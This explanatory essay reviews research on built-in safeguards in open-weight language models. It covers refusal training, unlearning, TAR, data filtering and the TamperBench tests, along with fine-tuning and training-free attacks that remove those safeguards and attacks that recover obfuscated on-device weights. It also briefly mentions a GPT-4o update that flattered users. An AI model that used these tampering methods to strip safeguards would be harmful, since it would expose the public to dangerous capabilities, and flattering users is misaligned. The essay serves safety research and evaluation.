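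A company that runs a model on its own servers can also add filters, which are separate programs that check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. Someone who runs the model at home can leave the filters out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters trivial to disable. Only a safeguard in the weights comes with every copy, and the user can try to remove it by *tampering*, which means changing the model's weights or internal activity.

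### Four kinds of built-in safeguard

- *Refusal training* teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It does not aim to remove the knowledge needed to answer them.
- *Unlearning* tries to remove or suppress knowledge of a dangerous subject after pretraining. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that text on the subject produces scrambled internal activity, while the activity for ordinary text stays the same.
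- *Tamper-resistant training* simulates tampering and adjusts the weights so that it fails.
- *Data filtering* removes dangerous material before pretraining, so that the model never learns it.

Refusal training and unlearning give little protection against further fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a handful of fine-tuning steps is enough to defeat refusal training. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports successful attacks on every unlearning method tested, with fine-tuning especially effective. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" that hides an ability, and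 a little more fine-tuning can bring the ability back.

Many of these studies measure dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a public test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge that someone making a weapon would probably need, rather than how to make one, so a low score suggests that the model would be of little help. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25%.

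### TAR, a training loop against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. For their main experiments they used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with eight billion weights, and repeated this loop 750 times:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the current model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, to restore the forbidden knowledge.
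2. Measure how well the attacked copy predicts text on the forbidden subject.
3. Work out how to change the original weights so that the attack would have been less successful.
4. Work out a second change that preserves the model's ordinary abilities, by keeping its internal activity on harmless text close to what it was.
5. Apply both changes and start again from the new weights.

The loop searches for weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

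a · L_TR(attack(θ)) + b · L_retain(θ)

L_TR measures the success of the simulated attacks, and L_retain measures the damage to ordinary abilities. The constants a and b set their relative importance. For biosecurity, a was 4 and b was 1.

The third step is difficult because a change to the original weights affects all 64 steps of the attack that follows. TAR approximates this effect by treating the attack as a fixed shift from the original weights to the attacked ones. The program calculates which change would improve the attacked copy and applies that change to the original.

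The choice of L_TR also mattered. Earlier researchers had rewarded the defender for making the attacked model's predictions as wrong as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model made huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model spreads its predictions over many possible next words. By the end of training, its predictions stayed spread out throughout the simulated attack.

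They then tested the finished models with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives average scores on WMDP, along with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. RMU is an unlearning method.

| Subject | WMDP, no safeguard | WMDP, RMU after attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks | MMLU without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
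| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR did far better than RMU on average, but an attacker can pick the attack that works best. In biosecurity, 18 of the 26 attacks left the TAR model at 30% or below, but six brought it above 50%. The best reached 68%, almost as high as the model with no safeguard. These results do not support the paper's broad claim that adversaries cannot remove the safeguard even after hundreds of steps. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR is less reliable against methods that train only a few weights and against some learning rates not used in its training. They expected later work could easily fix these weaknesses.

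TAR also strengthened refusal training, but the effect was smaller. After tampering, prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded about 64% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

### Later tests of TAR

A safeguard can resist tampering by ruining the model. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed the TAR safeguard, note that overwriting the weights with random noise would make them highly tamper-resistant but useless. Other researchers found that TAR damaged the model more than its published scores indicated.

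In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) warned against relying too much on such methods in their current state. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to train. They cite findings by Qi's and Che's teams that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

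In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) measured eleven models every 100 steps during 500-step attacks. They multiplied a safety score, the share of biosecurity questions the model got wrong, by a capability score, its average on three general tests. The model with TAR came last at 0.145, while a closely related model without it scored 0.316. The TAR model's safety score was 0.917, but its capability score was only 0.144. Random guessing would give a safety score of about 0.75, so the TAR model got fewer biosecurity questions right than it would have by guessing. It probably failed to give usable answers to many questions, whatever the subject.

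### TamperBench and its tuned attacks

Fine-tuning has many settings, such as the size of each adjustment and the number of steps, and a weak safeguard can look strong if the tester chooses them poorly. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore used a program to search for good settings. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials for each combination, or about 7,500 trials in all. Two of the nine were fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken safeguards by accident.

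They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were willing, specific and convincing. A trial counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU general-knowledge test. Without this limit, the search would have selected some badly damaged models. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when the search maximised harmfulness alone.

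All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their most effective attacks. The models with seven or eight billion weights and no added defence had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models didn't seem to resist attacks better. In a smaller set of trials, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, while a related model with eight billion weights scored 0.83 under the same attack.

Five of the 21 models had extra defences against tampering or harmful prompts. TAR lowered the worst-case score the most, by 0.12, but before any attack the model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro with TAR and 0.45 without it. About 8 points of this 27-point drop came from failing to follow the required answer format. The rest came from wrong answers, so TAR had damaged more than the model's ability to follow instructions.

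Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some of the designers had prepared for weaker attackers, such as a customer who hides a little harmful material in otherwise ordinary training data. In this easier setting, a defence called Booster cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after Hossain and colleagues tuned it. Both of the tuned defences they tested against full-strength fine-tuning let the score reach at least 0.82.

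These results cover safeguards that make a model refuse. Hossain and colleagues left data filtering out, although their software can test it.

### Tampering without training

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that simple methods without any training raised the success rate of harmful requests, which was below 10% in most cases, to between 16% and 96%. TAR held up better than SEAM, a safeguard meant to destroy a model's abilities when someone fine-tunes it for harm. On one set of requests, the best attack on the eight-billion-weight model succeeded 28% of the time against TAR and 73% against SEAM.

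*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in three other models, including one whose developers had built safety into its pretraining. Kuo and colleagues attribute the problem to the harmful knowledge a model acquires during broad pretraining, which means an attacker often only has to stop the model from refusing. TAR and SEAM were designed to make harmful fine-tuning fail, but they leave much of that knowledge in place.

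### Knowledge the model never learned

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. In a gentler version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

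The filtered models were much harder to retrain than models with unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific text related to biological threats, and the models still had substantially less of the unwanted knowledge than an unfiltered one. They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' biothreat scores. Circuit breaking had evidently hidden knowledge that the filtered models mostly lacked.

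Multiple-choice tests can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On the WMDP biology questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version that did not show the choices together. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance before tampering.

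Filtering can't stop a model from using information the user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. They argue that a model offers limited help when the user could find and read the same text without it. Casper and colleagues are less sure, since human experts find information in their field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

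O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about biological threats, on the theory that correcting a misinformed model would be harder than teaching one that lacked the information. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the false documents taught the models enough biology vocabulary to guess better.

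The wider evidence on filtering is mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best for whole areas of science or engineering. It has not produced durable safeguards against toxic language or for narrow scientific topics. Other researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Cybersecurity poses another problem because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

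### Scrambled weights on customers' devices

Some companies want to hide the weights themselves, which is much closer to hiding a key. A company might fine-tune a public model on private data and sell an app that runs the tuned model on customers' devices. It wants customers to use the model without being able to copy it.

Many devices have a trusted execution environment, the protected area that stronger versions of Widevine use. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) explains that this area is too slow and has too little memory to run a whole state-of-the-art language model. Designers therefore keep the light computations inside it and send the heavy matrix multiplications to an ordinary graphics processor, which the customer can inspect. To compute XW, where X is the input and W is a secret weight matrix, the protected area gives the processor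 a scrambled matrix W̃. The processor returns XW̃, which the protected area converts to XW. The scrambling works much like an internal encoding, since a later step undoes it.

Adding a random matrix R to the weight matrix W would hide the weights well. But for an input X, the protected area would then have to subtract XR, which takes as much work to compute as XW. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) uses this example to explain why designers choose simpler scramblings, such as reordering the columns of W and multiplying each by a secret number. White-box designers made a similar trade-off when they chose wide encodings with a simple structure.

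Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Game of Arrows* that these scramblings preserve the direction of each column of W. Multiplying a column by a positive number changes only its length, and reordering the columns changes only their positions. Fine-tuning usually changes the directions only slightly, so they remain nearly the same as those in the public model.

Suppose the public model has the columns (1, 2) and (3, −1), and fine-tuning changes them to (1.1, 2) and (3, −0.9). The protected area multiplies the first column by 5 and the second by 2, then swaps them, so the customer sees (6, −1.8) and (5.5, 10). Dividing the second number in each column by the first gives −0.3 and about 1.8. These ratios are close to those of the public columns (3, −1) and (1, 2), which are about −0.33 and 2, so the attacker can match the columns and recover their original order. The attacker can then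 estimate the original lengths by querying the model and fitting the lengths to its answers. Wang and colleagues showed that five widely used defences had this weakness.

They also proposed a stronger defence, ArrowCloak. If wᵢ is one column of the private weights, ArrowCloak replaces it with

pᵢ·wᵢ + qᵢ·v

before reordering the columns. The secret numbers pᵢ and qᵢ differ from column to column, but the secret arrow v is the same for all of them. Adding a multiple of v turns each arrow, so comparing directions no longer works. Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as *learning with errors*, a problem that many modern encryption schemes rely on.

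Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke ArrowCloak the following year in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. Because every column contains some of the same arrow v, a standard statistical method can find v's direction and remove it from all the columns at once. The attacker can then match the columns with the public model as before. Liu and colleagues recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the hidden order without querying the protected model. Their rebuilt text and image classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

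Liu and colleagues also found that the hardness argument for ArrowCloak ran in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues had rewritten ArrowCloak to look like learning with errors. To inherit that problem's hardness, they would have had to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors.

Using several shared vectors instead of one made the attack less useful but did not stop it. The rebuilt model agreed with the original on 95.5% of inputs with 64 vectors but only 48% with 512, although the attacker still recovered 99.98% of the order with 512. Using more vectors also increases the work done in the protected area.

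In *LoRO*, Xiong, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in earlier schemes and proposed their own. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues used a single method to break LoRO, ArrowCloak and a third scheme, TSQP. They showed that all three, and several others, combine the same four basic operations. They complain that designers in this field typically show that "a handful of obvious inversions fail" and then declare their scheme secure. Zhou and colleagues add two new operations, but they have tested the result only against their existing attack and acknowledge that this does not prove it secure.

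These attacks need a public model to compare with, so they provide little evidence about safeguards in a model that a company trains from scratch without ever publishing an earlier version. The language models that Zhou and colleagues attacked were also small, with at most 1.5 billion weights.

### What safeguards share with hidden keys

Possession helps the attacker in similar ways in both fields. Someone who has downloaded a model can try thousands of attacks without the developer noticing, and Hossain and colleagues needed about 7,500 trials to get their results. Automation could make such a search easier. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that an attacker may have a capable AI model to help with the engineering, so a safeguard mainly adds to the cost of an attack. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only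 minutes and cost tens of dollars, but they are unsure how hard it would be for an attacker to get suitable training data.

Designers in both fields have also overestimated security in their own tests. Casper and colleagues observe that tamper-resistance researchers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. Outside testers have found resistance to several hundred steps at best. Many white-box schemes likewise resisted the attacks their designers had considered but failed against new ones.

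Nobody can recall a released model. Casper and colleagues compare OpenAI's GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. The company could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. An attacker who removes a released model's safeguards can also publish the altered model for anyone to use, just as an attacker can publish an extracted key that all customers share. Thousands of open-weight models fine-tuned to disable safeguards are already available.

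Direct tests on models support all of these points except the last, which follows from how people distribute files. The history of white-box cryptography adds little evidence for them, or for the stronger prediction that every future safeguard will fail. Attackers extracted the keys from nearly every white-box AES program, but they used particular weaknesses, such as leaky nibble encodings and masks that linear algebra could remove, and fine-tuning exploits neither. The weight-scrambling schemes are a closer match, since attackers exploited the algebra of the secret scrambling, but these schemes protect a company's property and were not meant to stop a model from answering dangerous questions.

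The record of attacks on white-box keys is more useful as a guide to testing safeguards. Designers in the WhibOx contests could not choose which attacks their programs would face, and within weeks, people who studied the programs broke some that had resisted automatic attacks. TamperBench tunes its attacks to each model but uses a fixed set of methods, so a safeguard that passed could still fail against an attack designed specifically for it.

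### Where the comparison breaks down

An AES key has to be exactly right, and an attacker can check a guess by encrypting one block. A safeguard in model weights is a pattern of behaviour, so the attacker has no secret to find and can succeed in many ways. Partial success may be enough, since a model that answers half of all harmful requests is already a problem, and a copied model that agrees with the original on 95% of inputs may be worth using.

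The lack of an exact test can also hurt the attacker. A novice who gets a tampered model to answer a dangerous question may not know whether the answer is correct. TamperBench scores answers partly on how convincing they are, and a convincing answer can be wrong. Its results therefore show that tampering makes models comply, but not how much harm someone could do with the answers.

Tampering can damage a model, whereas extracting a key leaves the cipher working. A designer could try to use this difference by tying the safeguard to abilities the attacker wants to keep, as SEAM does. So far, this has not protected refusal safeguards well. All 21 models in TamperBench gave harmful answers after tampering that lowered their general-knowledge scores by no more than a tenth. TAR also makes the model less capable for honest users, even before anyone attacks it.

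The largest difference is that a decryption program must contain its key in some form, while a useful language model can do without most knowledge of biological weapons. The cipher SPACE is a partial counterpart, because its customers never receive the AES key. An attacker can replace the knowledge missing from a filtered model much more easily than that key, by training the model on scientific papers that contain it. O'Brien and colleagues stopped their attacks after 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what they had used to train the model. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined attacker could train the model for much longer.
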